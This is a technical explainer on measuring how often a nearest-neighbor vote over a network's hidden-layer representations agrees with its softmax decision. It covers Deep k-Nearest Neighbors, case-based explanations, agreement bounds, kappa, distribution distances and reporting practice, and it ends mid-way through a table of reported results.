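# Agreement between hidden-layer neighbor votes and a network's own softmax decision

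## The softmax head and the neighbor vote

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as an image or a sentence, to one of a fixed set of classes. Each layer transforms the previous layer's output into a new list of numbers. The last hidden layer produces a vector, and a linear rule turns that vector into a class. Another way to choose a class is to find the training examples whose vectors at that layer are closest to the input's and take their most common label. Developers sometimes show users these examples to explain the linear rule's answer, because people can read examples but not weight matrices. However, the linear rule's answer is computed without looking up those examples.

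### Two readings of one digit

This example uses a handwritten-digit network simplified to three classes (4, 7 and 9) and a last hidden layer of two units. The numbers are invented, and real layers have far more units, but the arithmetic is the same. An input's representation at a chosen layer is the vector of activations the layer produces for that input. For a blurry digit, the last hidden layer produces h = (2.0, 1.6).

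The softmax head is the network's last linear layer together with the softmax function. For each class c it has a weight vector w_c and a single number b_c, the bias, both fixed once training ends. From these it computes a score for the class, the logit:

z_c = w_c · h + b_c

Suppose that w_4 = (1, 0) and b_4 = 0, that w_9 = (0, 1) and b_9 = 0.2, and that w_7 = (0.5, 0) and b_7 = 0. The logits are then 2.0 for class 4, 1.8 for class 9 and 1.0 for class 7. The softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials:

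P(c | x) = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

This gives 0.46 for class 4, 0.37 for class 9 and 0.17 for class 7. The deployed output, the label the system acts on, is class 4.

The head separates any two classes with a flat boundary. *Looking in the mirror* (2025), a paper on explaining image classifiers, describes this boundary as a hyperplane in the space of representations, fixed by the difference between the two classes' weight vectors and the difference between their biases. In the example, the boundary is the line where the first coordinate exceeds the second by 0.2. The blurry digit's first coordinate exceeds its second by 0.4, so the digit falls on the 4 side, but close to the boundary.

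Now for the other reading. After training, the developer runs every training example through the network once and stores its representation along with its label. When a new input arrives, the system measures the distance from h to each stored representation and keeps the k closest. The neighbor vote is the most common label among them. With ordinary Euclidean distance and k = 5, suppose the search returns these images:

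| Training image | Representation | Distance from h | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.9, 1.8) | 0.22 | 9 |
| B | (2.0, 1.9) | 0.30 | 9 |
| C | (2.4, 1.6) | 0.40 | 4 |
| D | (1.5, 1.6) | 0.50 | 9 |
| E | (2.6, 1.6) | 0.60 | 4 |

The neighbor vote is 9, by three to two, and the head's output is 4. An input on which the two differ is a divergence. A divergence can occur even when the head makes no mistakes on the training data, and here it classifies all five neighbors correctly. The blurry digit is on the 4 side of the head's straight decision boundary, but more 9s than 4s are close to it.

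### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

The best-known version of the neighbor vote, *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018), searches for neighbors at every layer. Papernot and McDaniel wanted a classifier whose predictions had visible support in the training data, because a softmax head can assign high probability to inputs unlike any in that data. They reasoned that a misclassified image starts out, as pixels, in its correct class, so some layer must have moved it towards the wrong class. The labels of its neighbors at each layer should show which layer did this.

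The procedure changes only what happens at test time. The system first records the output of each layer on every training point. When a test input x passes through the network, the system finds the k training points with the most similar representations at each layer. Papernot and McDaniel used cosine similarity, with a hashing scheme that narrows the search to likely candidates. Each layer yields k labels, one from each neighbor.

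Each candidate class j then gets a nonconformity score α(x, j), which is the number of neighbors, summed over all layers, whose label is not j. A low score means that the training data around x supports the class.

A raw count is hard to interpret, so the procedure compares it with a calibration set, a batch of labeled examples that played no part in training. For each calibration example the system computes the nonconformity of its true label. The empirical p-value of class j is the share of those calibration scores that are at least as large as the test input's:

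p_j(x) = (number of calibration scores ≥ α(x, j)) / (number of calibration scores)

The prediction is the class with the largest p-value, and that p-value is the prediction's credibility. Its confidence is one minus the second-largest p-value.

Suppose the network that classifies the blurry digit has two hidden layers, with k = 5 at each. The neighbors are four 9s and one 4 at the earlier layer, and the three 9s and two 4s in the table at the last. Class 9 therefore has 1 + 2 = 3 neighbors from other classes, class 4 has 4 + 3 = 7, and class 7 has all 10. The calibration set contains ten images, with scores 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8. Three of these scores are 3 or more, so p_9 = 0.3. One is 7 or more, so p_4 = 0.1. None is 10 or more, so p_7 = 0. The prediction is 9, with credibility 0.3 and confidence 0.9.

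Those last two numbers are compatible. The confidence is high because the runner-up label has little support. The credibility is modest because seven of the ten calibration images had fewer neighbors against their true label than this digit has against its best one. The p-values are not class probabilities, since here they add up to 0.4. In Papernot and McDaniel's experiments, k was 75 and the calibration sets held 750 or 850 examples. They found high confidence on most inputs and focused on credibility, which varied more.

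The nonconformity of a class is the total number of neighbors minus the number that carry its label, and a lower nonconformity can never produce a lower p-value. So the class with the most neighbors, pooled across layers, always has the highest p-value, though another class may tie with it (rarely in practice, according to Papernot and McDaniel). Calibration changes how much support the system reports for a prediction, but it can change the prediction itself only in a tie.

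Accounts of the method differ on which labels the neighbors carry. Papernot and McDaniel used the labels in the training dataset, which makes theirs a gold-label vote. Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, applied the procedure to text classifiers and described the stored labels as the model's own predictions, which would make it a predicted-label vote. The two votes are identical if the network classifies its whole training set correctly, but can differ otherwise. Wallace and colleagues also used a simpler measure of support called conformity, the share of neighbors with the predicted class. For the head's answer of 4 in the example, conformity at the last hidden layer is two fifths.

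### What the system does with the vote

In Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, a vote among neighbors in the network's representations replaces the softmax head and determines the class. Su, Li and Lease (2023), in *Interpretable by Design*, do the same with language models. They pass a trained model's penultimate-layer representations to a classic method, such as a vote among five neighbors, and call the result a "wrapper box". The five neighbors faithfully explain the prediction because their votes alone determine it. But if a system counts many neighbors and shows the user only a few, the majority among those shown may differ from the majority among all those counted. Su and colleagues also state that a wrapper box does not aim to approximate the original network. Its neighbors explain the wrapper's prediction, which may differ from the one the discarded head would have made.

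A system can also keep the head and let the vote override it on some inputs. *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations* (Rajani, Krause and colleagues, 2020) uses the head's class if its probability exceeds a threshold τ, and the neighbors' vote otherwise. Each neighbor's vote has a weight proportional to exp(−d/T), where d is the squared distance and T is a temperature that controls how fast the weight falls with distance. If we skip the paper's normalization of the representations, class 9 gets 63% of the weighted vote on the blurry digit at T = 1 and 83% at T = 0.1. The head's top probability is 0.46, for class 4, so the system outputs the neighbors' answer, 9, at τ = 0.5 and the head's answer, 4, at τ = 0.4. Explaining an output of such a system therefore requires knowing whether the head or the neighbors produced it.

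In the remaining arrangement, the head makes every decision and people are shown the neighbors beside its answer. Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues (1999) proposed an early version for medicine in *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods*. It used a trained model, such as a neural network or a decision tree, as the distance measure for finding training cases similar to the one being explained. According to Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, the network predicted deaths from pneumonia, and the method compared patients by the Euclidean distance between their hidden activations. Keane and Kenny add that the paper gave no detailed results on how well this worked.

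Keane and Kenny call a pairing of this kind a twin-system, in which a network makes predictions and a separate case-retrieval module, running on the same data, explains them. They exclude hybrids in which the retrieved cases make the prediction or both modules predict. They read 90 candidate papers in full and found 34 that met the definition, describing 21 distinct systems. Fewer than five of the papers they examined had adequately tested whether the cases helped users.

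Papernot and McDaniel also displayed neighbors to help interpret predictions. A ResNet, a widely used image network, had classified a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball". They retrieved the ten nearest training images in the predicted class, which all showed basketball players, seven black and three white. When they cropped out the ball, the prediction changed to "racket" and the neighbors became white tennis players. They conjectured that the ball had contributed to the first prediction. The cropping is decent evidence for this because it changed the head's output. The neighbors are much weaker evidence, because a search confined to the predicted class would return basketball players even if the images closest to the photograph belonged to another class.

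This choice also arises in more recent work. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) describes a display of three training images beside a classifier's answer, for digits in the Kannada script of southern India. It compares plain nearest neighbors with images chosen to represent the predicted class. The class-based selection is meant to help non-experts notice when a query looks nothing like its assigned class. That may well help them catch errors, but it also makes disagreement between the neighbor vote and the softmax decision harder to see.

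*Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier, 2020) offers a justification for explaining the head's answer with neighbors. When another type of model makes the prediction, Hüllermeier writes, the nearest-neighbor method acts as "a kind of surrogate model". He considers this reasonable because most learning methods are more likely to put two similar objects in the same class than to separate them. He grants that exceptions necessarily exist; the blurry digit is an example.

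The justification is about tendencies and doesn't make the neighbors part of the computation. The head's output depends on h, the weights and the biases, so the head would still give class 4 a probability of 0.46 if every stored representation were deleted. The five training images nearest to this input helped shape the weights, but so did the rest of the training set, and the formula for the logits doesn't single out those five. Replacing the head with a vote links the neighbors to the answer by construction, but when the neighbors are only displayed, that link has to be measured.

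### Agreement, fidelity and faithfulness

The simplest measurement is the agreement rate, the share of inputs on which the neighbor vote and the softmax head choose the same class. It doesn't require correct labels for the test inputs, because it compares the two predictions only with each other.

Agreement is one measure of fidelity, which is how closely a substitute model reproduces the outputs of the deployed one. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, built decision trees to imitate neural networks and defined fidelity as the percentage of test examples on which the tree's class matched the network's. They measured accuracy separately, and the two can differ. On a heart-disease dataset, the tree matched the network on 94.1% of test examples and was correct on 81.8%. If the neighbor vote replaces the tree, their fidelity is the agreement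 rate. However, Craven and Shavlik fitted their trees to the network's answers, whereas a gold-label vote is not fitted to the head's outputs. Fidelity can also cover more than the top class, for instance by comparing the head's probabilities with the neighbors' vote shares.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the deployed output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation, and argue that faithfulness should be a matter of degree. Some authors call faithfulness "fidelity". *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a more behavioral definition for the explanations that language models give of their own answers, in which a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs.

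Agreement and fidelity compare outputs, while faithfulness concerns how the network produced its output. A mismatch between the neighbor vote and the softmax decision is evidence against the neighbors as an explanation. A match does not show that the neighbors had any part in the answer, because two procedures can produce the same output in different ways.

According to Jacovi and Goldberg, an interpretation is unfaithful if it results in a different decision from the model's. They derive this from an assumption they find in much of the literature, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Inferring faithfulness from a high agreement rate requires assuming that models that make the same predictions also reason in the same way. That is much harder to believe, and a test set covers only some of the possible inputs anyway. In the blurry digit example,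 changing the stored label of image D from 9 to 4 changes the neighbor vote to 4, so it agrees with the head even though the head's computation hasn't changed.

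## Setting up the vote and computing the agreement rate

Training fixes the softmax head's answer to every input, but the neighbor vote also depends on choices the developer makes afterwards: the layer, the distance measure, the number of neighbors k, the rule for ties, the search method and the labels the neighbors carry. These choices can raise or lower the agreement rate without any change to the network. The developer then runs both readouts on inputs the network never trained on and counts how often they match.

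### Choosing the layer

If the aim is to explain the head, the obvious choice is to find neighbors at the layer whose output the head receives. Later layers can still move an input away from neighbors found at an earlier layer. Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, found that agreement rose from the first layer to the last on both image datasets they tried.

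"The last layer" is too imprecise, though, because it could refer to several vectors, and distances can differ between them. Papernot and McDaniel describe the logits as the output of the penultimate layer. *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and DNN* (2018) uses "penultimate" for 256 numbers taken just before normalization and a step that sets negative values to zero, so the head receives a different vector from the one used in the search. It's safest to give the exact name and size of the vector.

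Some layers' outputs also need to be converted first. Early layers of an image network can output tens of thousands of numbers, which the developer must either flatten into one long vector or average. A text network produces one vector per word, so sentences of different lengths have representations of different sizes. Wallace and colleagues got a fixed size by taking either the final state of a recurrent network or the maximum of each feature across the sentence.

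Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025), in *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, compared layers by the accuracy of their neighbor votes and reported no agreement rate. They trained ResNet18, an image network, and ran the vote at each of its convolutional layers, which they numbered from 1 to 20. On MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), the middle layers gave the highest accuracy, in many cases higher than the network's own. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, layers 16 and 19 roughly matched the network, while accuracy dropped sharply at layer 15. The choice of layer affected accuracy much more than the choice of k.

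The vote's accuracy is useful to know if the vote will replace the head, but it is a poor criterion for choosing neighbors that explain the head's decisions, because a vote more accurate than the head must disagree with it on some inputs.

### Distance, k, ties and search

Euclidean distance compares the positions of two vectors, while cosine similarity compares only their directions. The choice between them may matter little on average. *k\* Distribution* (2023), a study of how classes cluster inside networks, computed its neighborhood statistics with four distances, including these two, and found only small differences in the averages. The choice can still change the vote for individual inputs. For the blurry digit, the five nearest images by Euclidean distance were A, B, C, D and E, in that order. Among those five, cosine similarity ranks E (a 4) ahead of D (a 9). With k = 4, the Euclidean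 vote is three to one for 9, and the cosine vote is a tie.

A small k makes the vote sensitive to single examples. A very large k brings in examples that have little to do with the input, and when k equals the size of the training set, the vote always goes to the most common class. Rare classes are at a disadvantage even when k is much smaller than that. With k = 75, for example, a class with 20 training examples can receive at most 20 of the 75 votes.

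*Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (2018) measured how agreement varies with k for a model that predicts with a distance-weighted vote over the whole training set. On a census dataset, the nearest example alone matched the full model's prediction for 85% of inputs, the nearest five for 91% and the nearest hundred for 96%. On a forest-cover dataset, agreement rose only from 76% to 83%. Because the full model is itself a vote over the training set, the two predictions must eventually agree as k grows, but this isn't guaranteed for a softmax head.

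Papernot and McDaniel chose k = 75 by a grid search. Wallace and colleagues also used 75 and wrote that their results were robust to the choice. Users won't look at 75 examples, so if the interface shows five, the relevant agreement rate is the one for k = 5.

The vote needs a rule for breaking ties, because an odd k prevents them only when there are two classes. With three classes and k = 5, the vote can split two, two and one. Reasonable rules choose the class of the single nearest neighbor, or the tied class whose neighbors have the smallest total distance. Many software libraries return whichever tied class comes first in their internal list, which is harmless if ties are rare. Giving ties to the head's class is a bad rule because it raises the agreement rate without any support from the neighbors. If there are many ties, the developer can compute the rate twice, counting them all as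 matches the first time and as divergences the second.

An exact search compares the input with every stored representation, or uses an index that guarantees the same result. An approximate search is faster but can miss some true neighbors. Wallace and colleagues replaced Papernot and McDaniel's approximate search with an exact one, a k-d tree, accepting the slower speed. An approximate search mostly replaces a missed neighbor with one slightly farther away, often of the same class, so the effect on agreement is probably small except near a decision boundary. Running both searches on a few hundred inputs and counting how many votes change is an easy way to check this.

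### Gold labels, predicted labels and the same-class filter

The neighbors can vote with their dataset labels (a gold-label vote), as in the work of Dong and colleagues, or with the network's own predictions for them (a predicted-label vote). Predicted labels usually raise agreement. At the last hidden layer, the head's class is a fixed function of the representation, so a close neighbor gets the same class as the input unless the head's decision boundary runs between them. Dataset labels aren't computed from the representation, so they can differ even between very close neighbors. The two votes can differ greatly if the dataset contains many labeling mistakes that the network did not learn.

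On single inputs, the gold-label vote can also match the head when the predicted-label vote does not. If an annotator had mistakenly labeled image A as a 4 and the head still classified it as a 9, the gold-label vote for the blurry digit would be three to two for 4, which matches the head's decision for that digit. The predicted-label vote would remain three to two for 9.

A gold-label vote tests whether the labeled data near the input support the head's prediction, while a predicted-label vote tests whether the head gives nearby examples the same label as the input. The predicted-label vote can therefore show full agreement even in a region where the head misclassifies every training example. If the interface prints dataset labels under the neighbors, the gold-label rate is the relevant one.

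*From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026), which studies a weighted naive Bayes classifier, uses a predicted-label measure that looks similar to the agreement rate. It is the share of each input's neighbors that have the input's predicted class, averaged over all inputs, which this report calls average conformity. If three of five neighbors match on every input, average conformity is 60% but the agreement rate is 100%.

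A display can also leave out the neighbors that would vote against the head, by restricting the search to training examples of the class that the head predicted. Papernot and McDaniel's basketball picture used this kind of same-class filter. If the vote is computed after filtering, the agreement rate is 100% by construction. For the blurry digit, the user would see C, E and three more 4s from farther away, and could not tell that the three nearest 9s were missing. A developer may have good reasons to display only same-class examples, but needs to compute the vote before applying the filter.

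### Running both readouts

The network must not have trained on the test inputs. A training example is its own nearest neighbor, at distance zero. With k = 1, its predicted-label vote always matches the head, and its gold-label vote matches exactly when the head classifies the example correctly, so the agreement rate adds no information beyond the head's accuracy. The developer also needs to process the stored examples and the test inputs identically, with random steps such as dropout and image cropping turned off.

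The agreement rate has other names. Yadav and Chaudhuri call it label agreement. Cohen, Giryes and Sapiro (2018), in *DNN or k-NN*, write it as P_SAME. In research on distillation, which trains a small "student" network to imitate a larger "teacher", it is called top-1 agreement. One minus the rate is called disagreement, or churn. If the deployed system does more than take the head's top class, for instance by applying a threshold, the count should use the label the system acts on.

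The agreement rate depends on the mix of inputs. Yadav and Chaudhuri used 1,000 test inputs from each dataset, with equal numbers from every class. This gives rare classes the same weight as common ones, but the rate can differ from the one users would see if most real inputs come from one or two easy classes.

### Why equal accuracy proves little

Two classifiers can have the same accuracy while making mistakes on different inputs, so similar accuracy does not show that the vote agrees with the head. Many papers still treat the neighbors as a fair account of the network because the two accuracies are close. Dong and colleagues, for example, describe their examples as aligned with the model's decision-making.

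Let a be the accuracy of the head and b the accuracy of the vote on the same inputs. The head is wrong on a share 1 − a of them and the vote on a share 1 − b. Even if they never err on the same input, these errors together cover no more than (1 − a) + (1 − b). On all the other inputs both are right, so they agree. Agreement is therefore at least

1 − (1 − a) − (1 − b) = a + b − 1

or zero, if that number is negative.

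Agreement also has an upper limit of 1 − |a − b|. If the head is more accurate, then on at least a fraction a − b of all inputs the head is right and the vote is wrong, so they choose different classes. The reverse holds if the vote is more accurate. Agreement reaches the limit when the less accurate classifier repeats every error of the more accurate one, with the same wrong class each time.

It also helps to know what agreement to expect if the errors were unrelated. Suppose that the vote is as likely to be wrong where the head is right as where it is wrong, and that wrong answers spread evenly over the other classes. With C classes, the expected agreement is

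ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) / (C − 1)

The first term covers inputs on which both are right, and the second covers inputs on which both choose the same wrong class.

The table applies these formulas to published accuracies. The first three rows come from Papernot and McDaniel and the last two from Wallace and colleagues. In both papers, the vote pools neighbors from several layers.

| Task | Head accuracy | Vote accuracy | Lowest possible agreement | Expected with independent errors | Highest possible agreement |
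|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 99.2% | 99.1% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 99.9% |
| SVHN, photographed house numbers | 90.6% | 90.9% | 81.5% | 82.5% | 99.7% |
| GTSRB, traffic signs | 93.4% | 93.6% | 87.0% | 87.4% | 99.8% |
| SST, positive or negative reviews (LSTM) | 86.7% | 86.6% | 73.3% | 76.9% | 99.9% |
| SNLI, whether one sentence follows from another (LSTM) | 81.2% | 81.0% | 62.2% | 67.6% | 99.8% |

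On SVHN, the vote and the softmax differ by 0.3 points in accuracy, which could mean that they disagree on 30 of every 10,000 images or on 1,850. On SST, the accuracies differ by 0.1 points, but the vote could still contradict the softmax on more than a quarter of the reviews. Across the five tasks and two network types that Wallace and colleagues compared in full, the accuracies never differed by more than 0.4 points. This supports their claim that the vote can replace the softmax without loss, but it doesn't show how often the two agree.

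Both classifiers are right more than 99% of the time on MNIST, so they have to agree on nearly every input, and a high agreement rate there is not very informative.

Accuracy also distorts comparisons between agreement rates. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of three independently trained models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The 55% model can agree with the 95% model on at most 60% of inputs, while the 75% model must agree with it on at least 70%. The 75% model therefore has the higher agreement rate, even though it has no special connection to the 95% model. The same distortion occurs when a developer compares a vote at an early, inaccurate layer with a vote at a late, accurate one.

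### A table of 10,000 inputs

Here is a constructed example with 10,000 test inputs and ten classes.

| | Vote is right | Vote gives the head's wrong class | Vote gives another wrong class | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head is right | 9,250 | – | 150 | 9,400 |
| Head is wrong | 140 | 350 | 110 | 600 |

The head's accuracy is 94.0%. The vote is right on 9,250 + 140 = 9,390 inputs, so its accuracy is 93.9%. The head and the vote choose the same class on 9,250 + 350 = 9,600 inputs, so the agreement rate is 96.0%. With these accuracies, the agreement rate could have been anywhere from 87.9% to 99.9%, and independent errors would have given 88.3%.

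The vote and the head disagree on the remaining 400 inputs, all of which a same-class filter would exclude. The head is right on 150 of them, the vote is right on 140, and the two predict different wrong classes on the other 110.

The overall agreement rate of 96% mostly reflects the inputs that the softmax head classifies correctly, because they make up 9,400 of the 10,000 inputs. Agreement is 9,250 / 9,400 = 98.4% on those inputs and 350 / 600 = 58.3% on the inputs it misclassifies. The neighbor vote therefore disagrees with about four in ten of the head's wrong answers, which the overall rate could lead readers to overlook. These are also the cases where an explanation may matter most.

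In this example, the vote and the head share many of their mistakes, although they agree less often when the head is wrong. The vote matches 58.3% of the head's wrong answers and differs on 250 of its 600 errors. If their errors were independent and wrong answers were spread evenly across classes, the vote would match only 0.7% of the head's wrong answers and 93.9% of its correct ones. Real errors are not evenly spread, since a blurry 4 is much more likely to be mistaken for a 9 than for a 0. But the vote is wrong on only 6.1% of all inputs, so even if every wrong answer went to the same confusable class, independent errors would produce only 6.1% agreement when the head is wrong.

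Unlike the overall rate, this split requires correct labels for the test inputs.

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, describes two more adjustments for accuracy. One divides the disagreement by the error rate of one model, here 4.0% / 6.0% = 0.67. The other rescales the disagreement from 0 at its lowest possible value, the best result, to 1 at its highest. Here the limits are 0.1% and 12.1%, so 4.0% becomes (4.0 − 0.1) / (12.1 − 0.1) = 0.33. Independent errors would give 0.97.

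### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960 and researchers often use to compare human raters, is the most common correction:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, but deciding what counts as chance is difficult.

The usual version of kappa computes chance agreement, p_e, from the predicted classes. For each class, it multiplies the share of inputs that the head assigns to the class by the share that the vote assigns to it, then adds up the products. If both choose each of the ten classes equally often, p_e is 0.10, and the 10,000 inputs give κ = (0.96 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 0.96. This chance level assumes that the head and the vote choose classes without regard to the input, so any two accurate classifiers will easily exceed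 it. A head and a vote with these accuracies and fully independent errors would agree on 88.3% of inputs and still have a kappa of 0.87.

*Beyond accuracy* (2020), which compares image networks with human observers, applies kappa to whether each answer is correct and calls the result error consistency. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) illustrates why this is needed with two observers who are each right 95% of the time and make independent errors. They are both right or both wrong on 90.5% of items. In the constructed table, both are right on 9,250 inputs and both wrong on 460, so p_o is 0.971. The chance level is 0.94 × 0.939 + 0.06 × 0.061 = 0.886, and κ is 0.74.

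Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as consistent, so the 110 inputs on which the head and the vote give different wrong answers raise the score, even though a user would see neighbors that contradict the network's answer. One way to correct this is to keep the 96.0% agreement on classes and use the 88.3% expected from independent errors as the chance level, which gives (96.0 − 88.3) / (100 − 88.3) = 0.66. This isn't a standard statistic, and it assumes that wrong answers spread evenly, but it measures agreement beyond what the two accuracies would produce on their own.

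*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets kappa using a model in which one classifier copies the other's response with some probability and otherwise responds independently, with the same overall frequencies. Kappa then equals the probability of copying. An error consistency of 0.74 is what we would get if the vote copied the head's success or failure on 74% of inputs. The vote does not actually copy the head, and this interpretation works only when the two accuracies are nearly equal.

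Kappa cannot reach 1 when the two accuracies differ. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) derives a general upper limit of (1 − d)² / (1 + d²), where d is the difference in accuracy. For a difference of ten points, the limit is 0.80. It is lower when both accuracies are high. Suppose the vote at an early layer has 84% accuracy and the head has 94%. They can be right or wrong together on at most 90% of inputs, and would be on 79.9% by chance, so error consistency cannot exceed 0.50. A low kappa at an early layer may therefore show only that the vote there is less accurate. Klein and colleagues prove that if one classifier makes no errors, error consistency is zero regardless of the other's errors. This is another reason not to compute it on training data that the network has fitted perfectly.

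No formula based on accuracy can remove the effect of inputs that are hard for every classifier. A smudged digit may mislead any network, so two unrelated classifiers will share some errors. Stanton and colleagues control for this when they test whether a student has learned from its particular teacher. They train another student on a different teacher and measure how often it agrees with the first teacher. A developer can apply the same control to neighbor votes by training the same architecture again from a new random start and computing the vote in the second network's representations. If this vote agrees with the first network's softmax decision as often as the first network's own vote does, the agreement comes from the task and the data, and the vote provides little information about the particular network that made the decision.

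### Comparing whole distributions

Comparing the head's probabilities with the neighbors' vote shares measures fidelity beyond the top class. For the blurry digit, the head's probabilities for 4, 9 and 7 are 0.46, 0.37 and 0.17, and the vote shares are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.

A common measure of the gap between two distributions p and q is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ_c p_c ln(p_c / q_c)

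The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it is not symmetric. Cohen and colleagues put the vote shares first and the softmax probabilities second, then averaged over all inputs. In this order the divergence is finite, because a class without votes adds nothing to the sum and the softmax gives every class a positive probability. A computer can round a very small probability to zero, so it's better to work with its logarithm throughout. For the blurry digit, the divergence is 0.23.

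The result is infinite in the other order, because the head gives class 7 a probability of 0.17 and the vote gives it zero, so the formula divides by zero. This happens for every input, since five neighbors can vote for at most five of the ten classes. Stanton and colleagues put the teacher's probabilities first, but their student also has a softmax, so they don't have this problem.

A standard fix is to add a small number of imaginary votes to each class, but the result depends heavily on how many are added. Adding one vote per class changes the blurry digit's value from infinity to 0.03, and adding a tenth of a vote per class changes it to 0.27.

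The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids the problem by comparing each distribution with the average of the two. It is symmetric, never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69), and is 0.07 for the blurry digit. The chi-square distance is also finite. One common form adds up (p_c − q_c)² / (p_c + q_c) over all classes and halves the total, which gives 0.11 here. Some papers don't halve the total, so a reported value can't be interpreted without its formula.

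*The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and DNN* compared softmax outputs with neighbor shares on CIFAR-10 and found a median chi-square distance of 0.143, which it takes as evidence that the two are very close. But that median uses, for each test image, whichever of the tested k values between 10 and 300 gave the smallest distance, so a system that has to fix k in advance will do worse.

These distance measures supplement the agreement rate but can't replace it. Probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 are very close to vote shares of 0.49 and 0.51, but the top classes differ. Distances also depend on how confident the softmax is. Dividing all the logits by the same positive number changes the probabilities but not the decisions. With k = 5, vote shares move in steps of a fifth, which adds some distance even when the two readouts broadly agree.

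### Confidence intervals and comparisons between layers

An agreement rate from a sample of inputs has sampling error. For N independently drawn inputs and a rate A that isn't too close to 0 or 1, an approximate 95% interval is

A ± 1.96 × √(A(1 − A) / N)

The overall agreement rate of 96.0% on 10,000 inputs has a 95% confidence interval of 95.6% to 96.4%. The 58.3% rate on the head's errors comes from only 600 inputs, so its interval is wider, from 54.4% to 62.3%. With 1,000 inputs in total, as in Yadav and Chaudhuri's tests, a similar network would make about 60 errors, and the interval for agreement on those would extend about 12 points either way. A developer who wants to measure agreement on errors therefore needs a much larger test set than one who needs only the overall rate.

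The formula is unreliable when the agreement rate is close to 100%. If 1,000 inputs produce no divergence, it gives an interval of zero width, though the true divergence rate could easily be 0.2%. When no divergence is observed, the 95% upper limit on the divergence rate is about 3/N, or 0.3% here. The Wilson interval, available in most statistics software, handles both situations.

*Beyond accuracy* warns that the approximation in Cohen's original paper for kappa's confidence interval was later shown to be wrong. Klein and colleagues recommend the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws N test inputs at random with replacement, keeps each input's two answers together, and recomputes kappa. The middle 95% of the resulting values is the interval. In their simulations with a true kappa of 0.5, the interval was about 0.2 wide even with 400 inputs. The estimates were also too low when accuracy was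 close to 100% and there were few inputs.

Comparing two layers requires a paired test, because both votes are checked against the same head on the same inputs. Suppose the vote at the last hidden layer agrees with the head on 9,600 of the 10,000 inputs and the vote at an earlier layer agrees on 9,570. The separate intervals overlap, but whether the difference is noise depends on the number of inputs on which exactly one of the two votes agrees with the head.

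If only the last layer's vote matches the softmax decision on 80 inputs, and only the earlier layer's vote matches it on 50, the difference of 0.3 points has an interval of about 0.1 to 0.5, and the last layer is probably better. If the counts are 330 and 300, the difference is still 0.3 points, but the interval is about −0.2 to 0.8, so the data don't show which layer is better. McNemar's test, which checks whether the counts are consistent with flips of a fair coin, gives p-values of about 0.01 in the first case and 0.23 in the second.

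With twenty layers and several values of k, some combination will look good by luck, so the developer should choose the settings on one set of inputs and report the rate on another. These intervals also don't cover variation between training runs. To see how much the rate depends on the random start, the developer has to retrain the network and repeat the measurement.

### What to report

Yadav and Chaudhuri state their datasets, distance, k, number of test inputs and layers in a few lines, which makes their result easy to interpret. They give one fraction per layer, with no interval and no split by whether the network was right. A fuller report would contain:

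- the exact vector used, with its layer, its size and any pooling or normalization
- the distance, k, the tie rule and the number of ties
- the search method and, if it is approximate, how often it changes the vote
- whether neighbors carry dataset labels or predicted labels, and the network's accuracy on its training set
- how many neighbors users see, and whether a same-class filter selects them
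- where the test inputs came from, how many there were, and whether the developer also used them to choose the settings
- the accuracy of the head and of the vote on those inputs, with the limits they place on agreement and the rate expected from independent errors
- the agreement rate with its interval, overall and separately for inputs on which the head is right and wrong
- the full table of counts, from which readers can compute kappa or any other measure they prefer
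- for any distance between distributions, the formula, the order of the two distributions and any smoothing

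## Agreement rates that have been reported

Few papers report how often the nearest neighbors and the softmax head choose the same class. Yadav and Chaudhuri, and Cohen and colleagues, measured this directly. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) measured it in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations* to test whether an explanation would convince a user. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) measured it in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* to check a definition. Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018) compared whole distributions in *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN* and did not report a rate.

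All five studies are at least five years old, and their networks are small by current standards. A dash in the table marks a detail missing from the description of the measurement.

| Study | Network and data | Vector searched | k | Distance | Neighbor labels | Test inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yadav and Chaudhuri | Small convolutional network, MNIST | Seven layers | 1 | Cosine | Dataset (implied) | 1,000 | 96.2% at the first layer, 99.8% at the last |
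| Yadav and Chaudhuri | Wide-ResNet, depth 10 and width 10, CIFAR-10 | Four layers | 1 | Cosine | Dataset (implied) | 1,000 | 32.8% at the first layer, 88.1% at the last |
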